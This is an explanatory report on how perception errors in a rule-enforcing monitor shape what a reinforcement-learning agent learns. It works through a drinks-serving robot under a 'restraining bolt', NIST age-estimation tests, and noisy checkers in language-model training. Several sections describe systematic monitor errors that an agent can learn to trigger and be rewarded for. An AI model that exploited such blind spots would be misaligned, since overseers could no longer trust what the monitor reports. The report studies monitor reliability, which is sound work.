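# How a monitor's perception errors shape what a constrained agent learns

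## What is a monitored agent, and what can its monitor get wrong?

A monitored agent is a robot or computer program that learns a task while a separate automated system, the monitor, watches events and enforces rules on how the agent may do it. The monitor might be a camera connected to software, or a program that checks a language model's answers. Keeping the monitor separate means that it can serve many agents, and that only the monitor needs the sensors the rule calls for. But the monitor acts on the labels its software gives to what it observes, and the agent learns from the consequences of those labels even when they are wrong.

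Often the label describes a person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that software that estimates age from a photo of a face could be used to control who can buy alcohol. If a robot that is still learning serves the drinks, the software's mistakes become part of the robot's training.

### The drinks robot

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2019), by De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, describes such a robot. It moves around a party, picks up drinks and snacks, brings them to guests and earns a reward for each delivery. Its own sensors detect its location and those of the items and people, but not who the people are. Left alone, it learns to carry one item to any person by the shortest path. The host wants every guest to receive exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. So a separate monitor, which the paper calls a restraining bolt, tracks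 each guest's identity, age and received items. The paper suggests that, in practice, a commercial face-analysis service could supply such information.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, here the robot, improves by trial and error. The *state* is the situation as the robot's sensors present it, which consists of its position and the locations of people and items. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as moving, grasping a glass or handing it over. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action, say 1 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. It starts out knowing which states and actions exist, but it has to try the actions to learn where they lead and what reward they bring.

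"As much as possible" means that the agent maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are successive rewards and the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. De Giacomo and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a delivery a hundred steps away still counts for about 90 per cent of one made now. The sum includes no rule about minors, so if the host wants one, the host has to build it into the robot's rewards, its observations or the actions open to it.

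### Rewarding, reporting and blocking

A monitor can change the robot's reward. It subtracts a penalty when the robot hands a beer to a guest whose label is "minor", and adds a bonus when the robot completes its round without breaking the rule. The robot can still physically break the rule, and learns only that doing so lowers its reward. De Giacomo and colleagues use a bolt that adds rewards this way, and they say they cannot guarantee obedience, even after training.

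A monitor can also report progress toward satisfying the rule. "Exactly one drink and one snack" depends on the past, and the robot has no memory of who received what. A guest in the same chair can look the same to the robot whether they are still waiting for a drink or already have one, so a policy based on the state alone must act the same way in both cases. The monitor therefore sends an extra signal, in effect "drink done, snack outstanding", which the robot treats as part of the state. The robot still doesn't see the ages and identities used to produce the signal.

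The monitor can instead block the action. For example, if the robot is about to hand someone a beer and that person is labeled "minor", the monitor keeps the gripper shut. Researchers call this kind of monitor a shield.

The effect of a wrong label depends on how the monitor influences the robot. Suppose the camera classifies a 30-year-old woman as 17. A monitor that works through rewards will penalize the robot for bringing her wine, and the robot will learn something false about serving wine at her table. A shield will immediately block the robot from serving her, whatever it has learned. A monitor that reports progress more often causes harm by confusing one person with another. If it mistakes the woman for her sister, who already has a glass, the robot receives the signal "drink done" and doesn't serve her.

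### Counting the errors

The monitor's verdict on a fact, such as "this guest is a minor", is an *event label*. A yes-or-no label can go wrong in two ways. Take a party of 100 guests, 20 of them minors, with invented counts throughout:

| | Label: minor | Label: adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True minor** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **True adult** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The 4 minors labelled "adult" are *misses*, because the monitor fails to flag a violation if the robot serves them beer. The miss rate is 4 out of 20 minors, or 20 per cent. The 8 adults labelled "minor" are *false alarms*, because the monitor flags conduct that the rule permits. The false-alarm rate is 8 out of 80 adults, or 10 per cent.

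The figures are easy to misquote because each rate has its own denominator. The monitor is wrong about 12 guests in 100, but 12 per cent is neither of the two rates. Of the 24 guests labelled "minor", 8 are adults, so one flag in three is a mistake even though the false-alarm rate is only 10 per cent. This happens because adults outnumber minors four to one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistaken flags.

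The *detection margin*, J, is one minus the false-alarm rate minus the miss rate, here 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.70. Statisticians call it Youden's index. Suppose the monitor deducts 10 points from the robot's score for every beer the robot serves to a guest labelled "minor". The robot then loses an average of 8 points per beer served to true minors, since the monitor catches 80 per cent of them, and 1 point per beer served to adults. The difference is 7 points, which is J times the 10-point difference a perfect monitor would produce.

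The same algebra holds for any reward or fine, as long as the errors depend only on the true facts. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of the automatic checkers that grade language models in training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write the average reward as a constant plus J times the true reward. In the drinks example, the constant is the 1 point that applies to every beer, whoever receives it.

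A perfect monitor has a J of 1. A monitor that tosses a coin has a J of 0, as does one that labels everybody an adult. The second would be right about 80 of the 100 guests at this party, but its fines would not help the robot distinguish minors from adults. When J is negative, the robot is fined more heavily, on average, for serving adults than for serving minors.

J does not show which error a monitor prefers. In a test that NIST published in 2014, a system set to catch 98 per cent of people under 21 would also have labelled 39 per cent of those over 21 as under age. That makes a miss rate of 2 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 39 per cent and a J of 0.59. The invented party monitor has the better margin, and it lets through ten times the share of minors. A host who dreads serving a child more than annoying an adult would reasonably choose the lower J. (Age software has improved since 2014.)

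### The two meanings of "false positive"

Most of the literature uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead of "miss" and "false alarm". Their meanings depend on what counts as a positive, which varies between fields.

| What happened | Plain name | Language-model training | Age-check testing | Everyday reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A violation gets through | Miss | False positive | False positive | Often "false negative" |
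| The monitor flags permitted conduct | False alarm | False negative | False negative | Often "false positive" |

"False positive" can refer to opposite mistakes, depending on what counts as the positive. In language-model training, a checker's positive is an answer it accepts as correct, so for Gupta and Joshi a false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward. In age-check testing, the positive is "old enough". *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the report of NIST's continuing test of age software, defines a false positive as a person below the legal limit whose estimated age reaches the required threshold. News readers are more likely to think of the positive as an alarm, as with a smoke detector, and to call it a false positive when a system flags an adult as a child. This report therefore uses "miss" and "false alarm" instead of "false positive"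 and "false negative". J is the same under either naming because it subtracts both error rates.

Which error counts as a miss depends on the rule the monitor enforces. Hanaoka and colleagues list teen chat rooms among the uses of age-estimation software. The rule there keeps adults out, so a miss is an adult who passes for a teenager.

A false alarm can also occur when the software estimates a customer's age correctly. Many age checks set a *buffer threshold* above the legal limit, such as 25 for a limit of 18, and customers whose estimated age falls below it must prove their age another way. A 22-year-old whose age is estimated correctly must still show a document. Hanaoka and colleagues count this as an error because the buffer exists only to make up for imperfect technology. They rejected the argument that such cases should be discounted because young adults should expect the inconvenience.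 With a buffer, the false-alarm rate therefore depends on both the threshold and the quality of the software.

### Random and systematic error

The camera labeled eight adults "minor". The table of guests doesn't show whether it would mislabel the same eight if it were run again, and this matters a great deal for learning.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) draw the distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* for checkers that grade language models, and it also applies to the party. An error is *random* if, given the true facts, its probability does not depend on the case or on what the agent does. For example, a faulty cable that flips one adult label in ten, whichever adult is in the chair, causes random error. The error is still random if the cable flips minors' labels at a different rate, because the definition lets the rate depend on the true facts.

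An error is *systematic* if it depends on features of the case or of the agent's behaviour. Suppose one table stands under a dim lamp, and everyone who sits there looks five years older to the camera. Minors at that table pass as adults every evening, and a robot that earns a reward for each delivery can learn that delivering beer there always earns the reward. A systematic miss that the agent can produce often enough for training to reinforce it is an *exploitable error*. Egashira and colleagues point out that random error rates stay constant throughout training, while systematic ones can shift as the agent learns to trigger or avoid the errors. A rate measured before training may therefore be out of date by the end.

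Even without a learning agent, the two kinds of error distribute harm very differently. Suppose the monitor reads every guest ten times in an evening, with the same 10 per cent false-alarm rate. If the error is random, about 52 of the 80 adults will get at least one false alarm, and almost certainly none will get ten. If the error depends entirely on the face, the same 8 adults will get ten false alarms each and the other 72 will get none. Both evenings produce about 80 false alarms in 800 readings of adults, and both give the same J. Taking the majority of three readings would cut the random false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, but it wouldn't help the 8 adults whose faces the monitor always misreads.

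### Why a misread face tends to be misread again

NIST found that real age-estimation software made both kinds of error at once when it was run on one man's self-portraits. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself daily since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues used 1,991 of the pictures, taken between the ages of 20 and 43. The estimates jumped about from day to day. All six algorithms in the original test also made him too old, typically by around five years, and the gap often persisted across the whole period. The researchers do not know why. Something in his appearance may cause it, or the software may be picking up information from outside the face. The test covered only one man, but a second photograph of him would have repeated most of the error.

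Some causes of lasting error are known. According to research cited in *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026), heavy drinking and smoking speed up the visible ageing of a face, and these effects persist from one reading to the next. Other errors come from the software and affect whole age groups. The model in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) guesses too high for young people and too low for old ones, switching at around 30 to 40. On one collection of photographs, its average error ranged from 3.3 years too old for the youngest people to 4.8 years too young for the oldest. These errors almost cancelled out over the whole collection, leaving an average of −0.08 years, so the model would look unbiased to anyone who checked only that figure. A monitor that enforces a minimum age of 18 will miss more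 underage people if it overestimates the ages of the young.

If part of the error is specific to the person, an earlier photograph of them at a known age should help correct it. Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother (2023), in *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)*, the specification for NIST's test, included a function for this, intended for people who "look young for their age". Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, a set of conference slides, reports that the extra photograph reduced the average difference between estimated and true age from 3.02 to 1.99 years for one algorithm and from 5.49 to 3.63 for another. Most of the other algorithms gave the same estimate with or without it. The gains are consistent with a personal, repeating error but don't prove one, because the known age is itself a strong hint: someone who was 40 in one photograph is unlikely to be 20 in another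 from the same archive. Hanaoka and colleagues also note that most real systems keep no earlier photographs with known ages, and a monitor at a party would have none to correct its estimates of the guests' ages.

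## What does the agent learn when the monitor's labels are wrong?

A robot that trains at a party cannot check the ages its monitor reports, so it learns from wrong ages the same way it learns from right ones. The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues is useful for tracing the effects of these errors because they specify each step from the sensor to the reward and prove a theorem about the result.

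### Two descriptions of one party

In the theory, the state of the world, w, is everything about the party at one moment. Neither the robot nor the bolt has access to all of w. Each has *features*, which are functions that take w and return a value such as a position, a colour, or a yes or no. The robot's features make up its state, s. The bolt's features make up a second description, ℓ, which covers who each guest is, how old they are and what items they have received.

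The robot never observes ℓ, and the bolt requires no information about the robot except the rough size of its usual rewards. s and ℓ are related because both come from the same world, but nobody has to write down how. For example, both change when the robot hands a glass to the person at the left-hand table.

This separation lets several agents use the same bolt. In another experiment, using the video game Breakout, De Giacomo and colleagues attached the same bolt to a paddle that could only move sideways and to one that could also fire at the bricks. The bolt's rule was to clear the columns from left to right, and the two agents learned different policies that both followed it. A bolt with a bad camera would be just as easy to reuse, and every robot that used it would train on the same mistakes.

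### From a rule to a state of progress

The host's rule concerns a whole evening, so the bolt needs a language for sequences of events. De Giacomo and colleagues use linear temporal logic over finite traces, LTLf for short. A trace is a finite list of snapshots, each recording which facts hold at that step. The logic adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": □ means "at every step from now on", ◇ means "at some step, now or later", and ○ means "at the next step". (They also allow an extension, LDLf, which can describe patterns of events in the manner of a text search.)

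The paper gives the party rule in words. For a single guest, the parts that concern drinks could look like this:

- □ ¬(wine ∧ minor): the guest never receives wine while the fact "minor" holds.
- ◇ drink: the guest receives a drink at some point.
- □ (drink → ¬○◇ drink): once the guest has received a drink, no other drink follows.

The word "minor" in the first formula is only a symbol. Whether it holds at a given step depends on the bolt's sensor readings.

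Any such formula has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as each snapshot arrives. The automaton ends in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. For one guest, four states are enough to record progress: nothing served, drink served, snack served, and both served. Two guests require sixteen states, one for each combination, plus a failure state. The automaton enters the failure state if a guest labelled "minor" is served wine or any guest is served a second drink, and it then stays there.

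The bolt runs the automaton, sends the automaton's current state, q, to the robot, and gives the robot a bonus when the automaton reaches an accepting state. To speed up training, De Giacomo and colleagues give part of this bonus early, as the automaton makes progress. The robot can't tell anyone's age from q, so it finds out that wine would break the rule at a table only by serving it there.

### What the theorem promises

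Call the robot's original learning problem M = ⟨S, A, Tr, R⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, Tr the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and R the reward. The bolt holds rules φ₁ to φₘ. Each rule φᵢ has a bonus rᵢ and an automaton with states Qᵢ, and the accepting states among them form the set Fᵢ. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning under the bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on a larger problem:

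M′ = ⟨Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S, A, Tr′, R′⟩

R′ = R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, summed over every i for which the new automaton state qᵢ′ is in Fᵢ

The robot can treat the automaton's state as one more sensor reading and use a standard learning algorithm on the larger problem, M′. An optimal policy for M′ is also optimal for the original problem with the bolt attached, so it maximizes the total of the robot's own rewards and the bolt's bonuses.

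The proof has to show that the hidden facts ℓ add nothing once q and s are known. It relies on the fact that the automaton's next state depends only on q and the next facts, ℓ′. But ℓ′ can depend on ℓ, since a guest who is a minor now will still be one a step later. The conclusion therefore holds only if q and s already contain any information in ℓ that helps predict ℓ′, a condition the proof does not state. At a party where everyone keeps the same seat, this condition holds because a guest's seat determines their age. If new guests take the seats every evening, the robot cannot tell before a delivery whether the person in front of it may have wine, so it has to settle for a policy that suits the average guest.

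Something similar seems to have happened in a Pac-Man experiment in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026), where the bolt penalised the player for eating any ghost except blue ones. Players trained with a standard algorithm called PPO ate about 1.8 blue ghosts per game with no rule, but only 0.7 under the bolt. Neufeld and colleagues think the likely reason is that these players had trouble telling the ghosts apart. Players trained with another algorithm, DQN, still ate about 1.9 blue ghosts per game under the bolt. An agent can thus stop doing something permitted even when the monitor labels everything correctly, if the agent itself cannot see the difference the rule depends on.

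### The party in simulation

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the party with two people and two kinds of drinks and snacks. The simulator was an abstract version of a scenario from RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. The people sat at tables in known positions, and the robot had a map of the room. After about a minute of simulation, the robot had settled on a policy that satisfied the rule by delivering one drink and one snack to each person.

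In the simulator, the bolt read identity and age from virtual sensors. The paper suggests a Microsoft face-analysis service for real use, but only in a footnote, and the experiment did not include a classifier that makes mistakes. The experiment shows that the robot can learn a rule about facts it cannot detect, provided that the bolt can detect them.

### Two guests, both misread

The paper does not discuss wrong labels, so applying its theorem to them is an inference from its definition of a feature, which can be any function of the world's state. The definition does not require the feature called "minor" to be true of minors. If a camera always misreads the same people in the same way, its label is still a function of the world's state, and the theorem still applies. The robot learns a policy that is optimal for the labels the bolt reports, and longer training brings it closer to that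 policy even if the host intended something else.

Suppose that Anna is 30 and the camera always reads her as a minor, while Ben is 16 and the camera always reads him as an adult. The bar has plenty of wine and juice. Each guest must receive one drink, which leaves four possibilities:

| Anna's drink | Ben's drink | Under the host's rule | As the bolt judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Juice | Allowed | Violation |
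| Juice | Juice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Juice | Wine | Violation | Allowed |
| Wine | Wine | Violation | Violation |

The robot can earn the bonus with either of the two middle rows, and its ordinary rewards determine which one it prefers. If the juice is closer, the best policy is juice for both, just as it would be with correct labels.

If the wine is closer, both errors matter. The best policy would bring wine to Anna and juice to Ben if the labels were correct, but with the camera's labels it brings juice to Anna and wine to Ben. At the paper's discount factor of 0.999, a ten-step detour lowers the value of everything after it by only about 1 per cent, but that is enough to decide which policy is optimal. A real training run might still end with a policy that brings juice to both, because De Giacomo and colleagues trained long enough to find a policy that follows the rule, which was generally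 not the optimal one.

The false alarm discourages the robot from serving Anna wine, because any policy that does so loses the bonus. The miss lets the robot serve Ben wine without losing the bonus, and it will do so if something else in the task makes wine attractive. Neither error would show up in the training results, because the paper's score counts the drinks and snacks delivered, up to four, and the robot that serves Ben wine gets full marks.

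A false alarm about one guest can remove another guest's protection. Suppose that the camera now reads Ben correctly but still misreads Anna, and that the bar has one glass of wine and one of juice. The robot could satisfy the host's rule by giving Anna the wine and Ben the juice. But the bolt registers two minors and only one glass of juice, so the robot cannot earn the bonus. It still earns its ordinary reward for each delivery, so its best policy is to deliver both snacks and the juice, and then the wine. That last delivery counts as a violation and ends the round, but the robot has nothing left to earn by then. It gains as much by giving the wine to Ben as to Anna, so which of them gets it depends on the distance to each table.

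This happens because the robot gets a single bonus for following the whole rule. A bolt that fined the robot for each glass of wine served to a guest labelled as a minor would prevent this, as long as the fine was larger than the reward for a delivery. The robot would then leave the wine on the bar, and one guest would go without a drink.

### Errors during training and errors afterwards

During training, the camera's labels shape the robot's policy through both the bonus and the automaton state, and the distortion from wrong labels remains when training ends. If the host then buys a perfect camera, the robot will still bring juice to Anna. Since it knows her only by her seat, it will also bring juice to the next person who sits there, whatever their age. Only further training with correct labels would change this.

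Once learning has stopped, rewards no longer affect the policy, so a wrong label can affect the robot only by putting the automaton in the wrong state. The policy may be sound, but the robot then applies it to a situation it is not in.

De Giacomo and colleagues train the policy in simulation and then run it in the real world, assuming that real sensors replace the virtual ones. In a simulator, a guest's age is whatever the programmer entered, so the labels are correct unless somebody adds errors on purpose. This protects the policy from wrong labels during training, but the robot can still encounter them afterwards. The researchers say that, with enough training, the policy will in general satisfy the rule in the real world, but that can hold only if the real sensors report what the virtual ones would have reported.

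If the robot serving Anna and Ben trained on correct labels but now works with the faulty camera, it still brings Anna her wine, as it should. The camera mislabels her as a minor, so the automaton moves to the failure state. Every training round that reached this state ended there, so the robot never learned what to do next. Whether Ben gets his snack now depends on a part of the policy that was never trained.

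The miss, however, does no harm after training. The robot has learned to bring juice to Ben's table and continues to do so even when the camera takes him for an adult. The miss could lead to wine for a child during training, whereas the false alarm disrupts the evening afterwards. Mistaken identity can do damage at either time, because the robot may credit one guest with another's drink and keep that record.

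These cases assume that the robot stops learning once it starts work. A robot that keeps learning at real parties is exposed in both ways at once.

### Why the bolt cannot promise obedience

Even with perfect labels, the theorem guarantees only the best available policy, which may still break the rule. A bolt can contain any features and any formula, so its designer can specify a rule the agent cannot follow. In slides for an October 2018 talk, De Giacomo and colleagues say that if the learned policy fails to satisfy the rule, no policy could have satisfied it.

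That holds only if the bonus is large enough. The robot maximises the sum of all its rewards, so it will give up a bonus of 1 for extra deliveries worth 3. The paper notes that the bolt has to scale its bonuses to the robot's own rewards, but treats the choice of scale as out of scope.

A host who wants certainty has to check the finished policy. De Giacomo and colleagues explain that this requires a model of how the robot's actions affect the bolt's features, which learning does not need. With such a model, a program can search the policy's possible outcomes for violations. For the party, the model would also have to include the camera's mistakes, because a program that treated the camera's labels as correct would approve a policy that serves wine to Ben.

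### Later bolts and the labels they assume

Most of the later work improves the rules and the rewards. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found that rewarding an agent for compliance can give it a reason to prolong the task. A conditional rule such as "if you are at a tree, do not take wood" counts as satisfied at every step where the agent is not at a tree, so the agent keeps collecting the reward without doing anything.

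In one example, a merchant gathers goods and takes them to market. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus would have to be above 103 to stop the merchant from taking wood, but below 60 to stop it from lingering in a dangerous area to collect more bonuses. No bonus can prevent both behaviors, even though the labels are correct.

Their remedy, the *normative restraining bolt*, fines the agent for violations instead. It also resets the automaton after a violation so that it can catch the next one. The reset would help with some wrong labels too. If the camera misread Anna after training, the bolt would register a violation of the alcohol rule and reset, and the robot could continue its round. During training, the robot would still be fined for false alarms and would not be fined for violations the monitor missed.

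A year later, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan used multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to treat each rule as a separate objective, and ranked the rules by importance. They prove that a policy that is optimal for every rule at once minimises the expected number of violations, with later violations counting for less. Where rules conflict, the policy satisfies the most important rule as well as it can, then the next.

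The proof requires the bolt and the environment to share a labelling function, which assigns to each state and action the facts that hold there. If that function came from the faulty camera, the guarantee would cover only the violations the camera reports, and a robot that served Ben wine every evening would have a violation count of zero. The method also computes the smallest fines that produce the desired policy when the labels are correct. Those fines could be too weak if the monitor overlooks some violations.

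The 2026 Pac-Man experiments applied these bolts to larger problems, where neural networks estimate the value of each action or choose the actions directly. Players with no rule ate more than 3.6 ghosts per game on average, while players under a bolt that forbade eating any ghost ate fewer than 0.01. Neufeld and colleagues again take the labelling function as given, and they acknowledge that this would be a strong assumption in many real problems. They suggest that a separate technique, such as software that detects objects in images, could supply the labels. They also warn that an incorrect or noisy labelling function can cause unwarranted or missed punishments, which can slow learning and worsen the policy. They leave that problem for future work.

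All three of these papers assume that the labels are correct. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a thesis that extends the same line of research, introduces a bolt that permits a violation when the values behind a rule justify it. That helps in situations the rule was not written for. A camera that misreads a guest is a different problem, because the bolt may then apply a correct rule to the wrong person.

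*Noisy Restraining Bolt* (2021), an older design, drops the assumption. Its bolt receives a noisy observation of the world, and classifiers estimate the probability that each fact holds. The rewards depend on these probabilities as well as on the automaton, so an uncertain reading can count for less than a confident one. If the camera's reading gave a 55 per cent chance that Anna is a minor, a penalty scaled to that figure would be little more than half the full amount, and the robot might still gain more reward than it lost by bringing her wine. If the reading were 95 per cent every time, she would be hardly better off than under the original bolt.

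## When do random errors wash out in training?

The camera that misread Anna and Ben made the same mistake every time. A camera with random errors might read Anna as a minor tonight and as an adult tomorrow, and a robot that serves her often enough will get both readings. The errors wash out if the robot still learns the policy it would have learned from correct labels, even if it takes longer. Whether it does depends on the average reward the noisy labels produce.

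### The average of a noisy reward

Suppose that a monitor pays 1 after each delivery unless it sees a violation. Let r be the reward a perfect monitor would pay, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. After a permitted delivery (r = 1), the real monitor pays with probability 1 − f. After a violation (r = 0), it pays with probability m. One formula covers both cases:

average observed reward = m + (1 − f − m) r = m + J r

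With a fine of c, as in the earlier 10-point example, the average deduction is also J times the true fine plus a constant, fc.

Suppose a monitor has 5 per cent false alarms and 10 per cent misses, so J is 0.85, and one way of serving obeys the rule in 90 per cent of deliveries while another obeys it in 60 per cent. A perfect monitor would give them average rewards of 0.90 and 0.60, and the noisy one gives 0.865 and 0.61. The errors multiply the gap by J, but the better way still gets the higher reward.

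If both error rates are 50 per cent, J is 0 and both ways of serving earn 0.5, so the robot can't learn which is better. If false alarms stay at 50 per cent and misses rise to 60 per cent, J is −0.1. The better way then earns 0.51 and the worse one 0.54, so the robot learns to prefer the worse one.

The same holds for the total reward over a training round if every policy collects the same number of rewards. The constant then adds the same amount to every policy's total, so the policies' ranking doesn't change.

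### How large the penalty can be

The constant does matter if the robot can avoid it. If the monitor checks only alcohol, the robot receives an average penalty of fc for each glass of wine it serves to an adult, and it can avoid that penalty by serving juice.

Suppose that serving alcohol is worth 1 more to the robot than serving a soft drink, and that the monitor deducts c whenever it flags the guest as a minor. With an adult, alcohol is better by 1 − fc on average, which is positive if c is below 1/f. With a minor, the difference is 1 − (1 − m)c, which is negative if c is above 1/(1 − m). The robot therefore serves adults and refuses minors only if

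1/(1 − m) < c < 1/f

With 5 per cent false alarms and 10 per cent misses, the penalty has to lie between 1.11 and 20. Other monitors leave more or less room:

| Monitor | False alarms | Misses | J | Lowest penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | No limit |
| This example | 5% | 10% | 0.85 | 1.11 | 20 |
| The invented party monitor | 10% | 20% | 0.70 | 1.25 | 10 |
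| The strict setting in NIST's 2014 test | 39% | 2% | 0.59 | 1.02 | 2.56 |

With a perfect monitor, a cautious host can set a very large penalty without losing anything. With the monitor in this example, a penalty of 30 reduces the robot's reward by an average of 1.5 per glass of alcohol served to adults, which is more than it gains by serving the alcohol, so it will serve everyone soft drinks. It will never break the rule, and J will still be 0.85.

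Some penalty works whenever J is above zero, because 1/(1 − m) is below 1/f exactly when f + m is below 1. The range of workable penalties depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The highest workable penalty is (1 − m)/f times the lowest, which is 18 times in this example but only about 2.5 times for the strict 2014 system. If some deliveries of alcohol are worth three times as much to the robot as others, no single penalty would work for all of them with that system. If false alarms are more common in one group of guests than in another, each group has its own upper limit on the penalty.

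### What the robot needs besides a positive J

The calculation assumes that the robot can tell adults from minors by some cue, such as a fixed seat. If it has no such cue and one guest in five is a minor, the monitor in this example flags 22 per cent of all servings (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05). The robot then serves alcohol to everyone if the penalty is below about 4.5 and to no one if it is higher, so no size of penalty produces the policy the host wants.

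For errors to wash out, they also have to be drawn anew each time. With the camera that always misreads Anna and Ben, any penalty above 1 stops the robot from serving Anna wine, but Ben is unprotected however large the penalty is.

Many real checkers make lasting errors of this kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of the tests that grade programs written by language models, points out that a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. By contrast, experiments on robustness to noise usually choose at random whether to flip each verdict, independently of earlier ones.

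Finally, the robot needs enough attempts. With a penalty of 10, serving alcohol to an adult usually gives a reward of 1 but gives -9 about once in twenty times, for an average of 0.5. As a rough statistical rule, the robot can tell that serving adults is worthwhile once the average reward is two standard errors above zero. That takes about 76 servings with a penalty of 10, but only about five with a penalty of 4. A penalty near the upper limit can therefore give the right result on average and still make the robot slow to learn.

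### Correcting the reward

A designer who knows the monitor's error rates can change the rewards to cancel the errors on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, first posted in 2018, call the result a *surrogate reward*. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix, which lists how often the monitor reports each verdict for each true case. For alcohol at the party, it looks like this:

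| | No flag | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Minor** | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The host wants an average deduction of 0 for adults and c for minors. The designer therefore looks for two amounts, x when there is no flag and y when there is one, that give those averages:

0.95x + 0.05y = 0

0.10x + 0.90y = −c

Multiplying the inverse of the matrix by the intended rewards solves the equations and gives x = 0.059c and y = −1.118c. With a penalty of 30, the robot gets a bonus of about 1.8 for each serving the monitor doesn't flag and loses about 33.5 for each one it does. For adults, the bonuses and fines cancel out on average, so the robot serves them alcohol again and the penalty no longer has an upper limit.

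The corrected rewards vary more, so the robot needs more experience. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still converges to the best policy. With two reward values, their upper bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/J². Compared with a J of 1, the bound is about 1.4 times as large at 0.85 and 100 times as large at 0.1. At a J of 0, the matrix has no inverse and the method stops working.

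Designers rarely know the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them by collecting many noisy rewards for the same state and action, taking the most common one as the truth and counting how often the others occur. This works only if the true reward for that state and action is always the same and most readings are correct. The method would fail with a camera that always misreads Anna, because every reading would agree and the estimated error rate would be zero.

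Wang and colleagues ran experiments on games and control tasks that were standard at the time. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for every step, up to 200. When they changed 70 per cent of these rewards to −1, five algorithms averaged only 12 to 57. With surrogate rewards based on the known error rate, the same algorithms scored 87 to 195.

The constant in the reward formula probably explains much of the failure. This noise never turns a −1 into a 1, so J is 0.3, well above zero. But the average reward per step is −0.4, so the agent does best by letting the pole fall. The surrogate reward counts each observed 1 as about 5.7, which brings the average back to 1.

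On five Atari games, surrogate rewards that corrected for estimated error rates raised scores by an average of 84.6 per cent when 10 per cent of rewards were wrong, and by 80.8 per cent when 30 per cent were. But at the 30 per cent level, two of the five games had lower scores with the correction than without it.

### When the reward has more than two values

With three or more possible rewards, random errors can change which policy is best even when the monitor is usually right. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 4 and 5, and the monitor reads a 5 as a 0 30 per cent of the time but makes no other errors. The best action then has an average recorded reward of 3.5, below the second-best action's 4.

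In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) studied noise that can have this effect. One earlier approach trained a neural network to predict the average observed reward, which helps only if the noise leaves the best policy unchanged. Surrogate rewards can handle the example above, but they require a fixed list of possible rewards. They also treat each observed reward separately, so they cannot use the fact that similar situations tend to have similar rewards.

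Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict how often each reward value appears in a given situation, and used the most common value as the reward. In the example, that value is 5, which is correct, but it would be 0 if the monitor made the error more than half the time. They tested the method on four simulated robots that hop, run, walk or reach for a target. It had the best score, or came within 5 per cent of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. Surrogate rewards did worse than no correction on two of the four robots, even with the true confusion matrix.

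### Language models and noisy checkers

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. In a common form of training, the model writes several answers to each question and an automatic checker marks them right or wrong. An algorithm such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares each answer's reward with the group average and makes the better answers more likely. Here a miss is a wrong answer the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a right answer it rejects.

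Subtracting the group's average removes the constant from the reward formula, so these experiments test the effect of J without the complication of the penalty range.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for how p, the probability of a wrong answer, changes during training. In its simplest form, it is

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is above zero, noise changes the speed of learning and leaves the final result the same.

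The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. The training set had 10,239 problems, and the model wrote eight programs for each. The researchers flipped the checker's verdicts at random, independently for each program, and ran each setting five times. They measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8 per cent.

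| J | Misses | False alarms | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero, and forgot nearly everything when J was slightly negative. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so the results do not show whether noisy training eventually catches up. Rad and colleagues leave that question open for their experiments.

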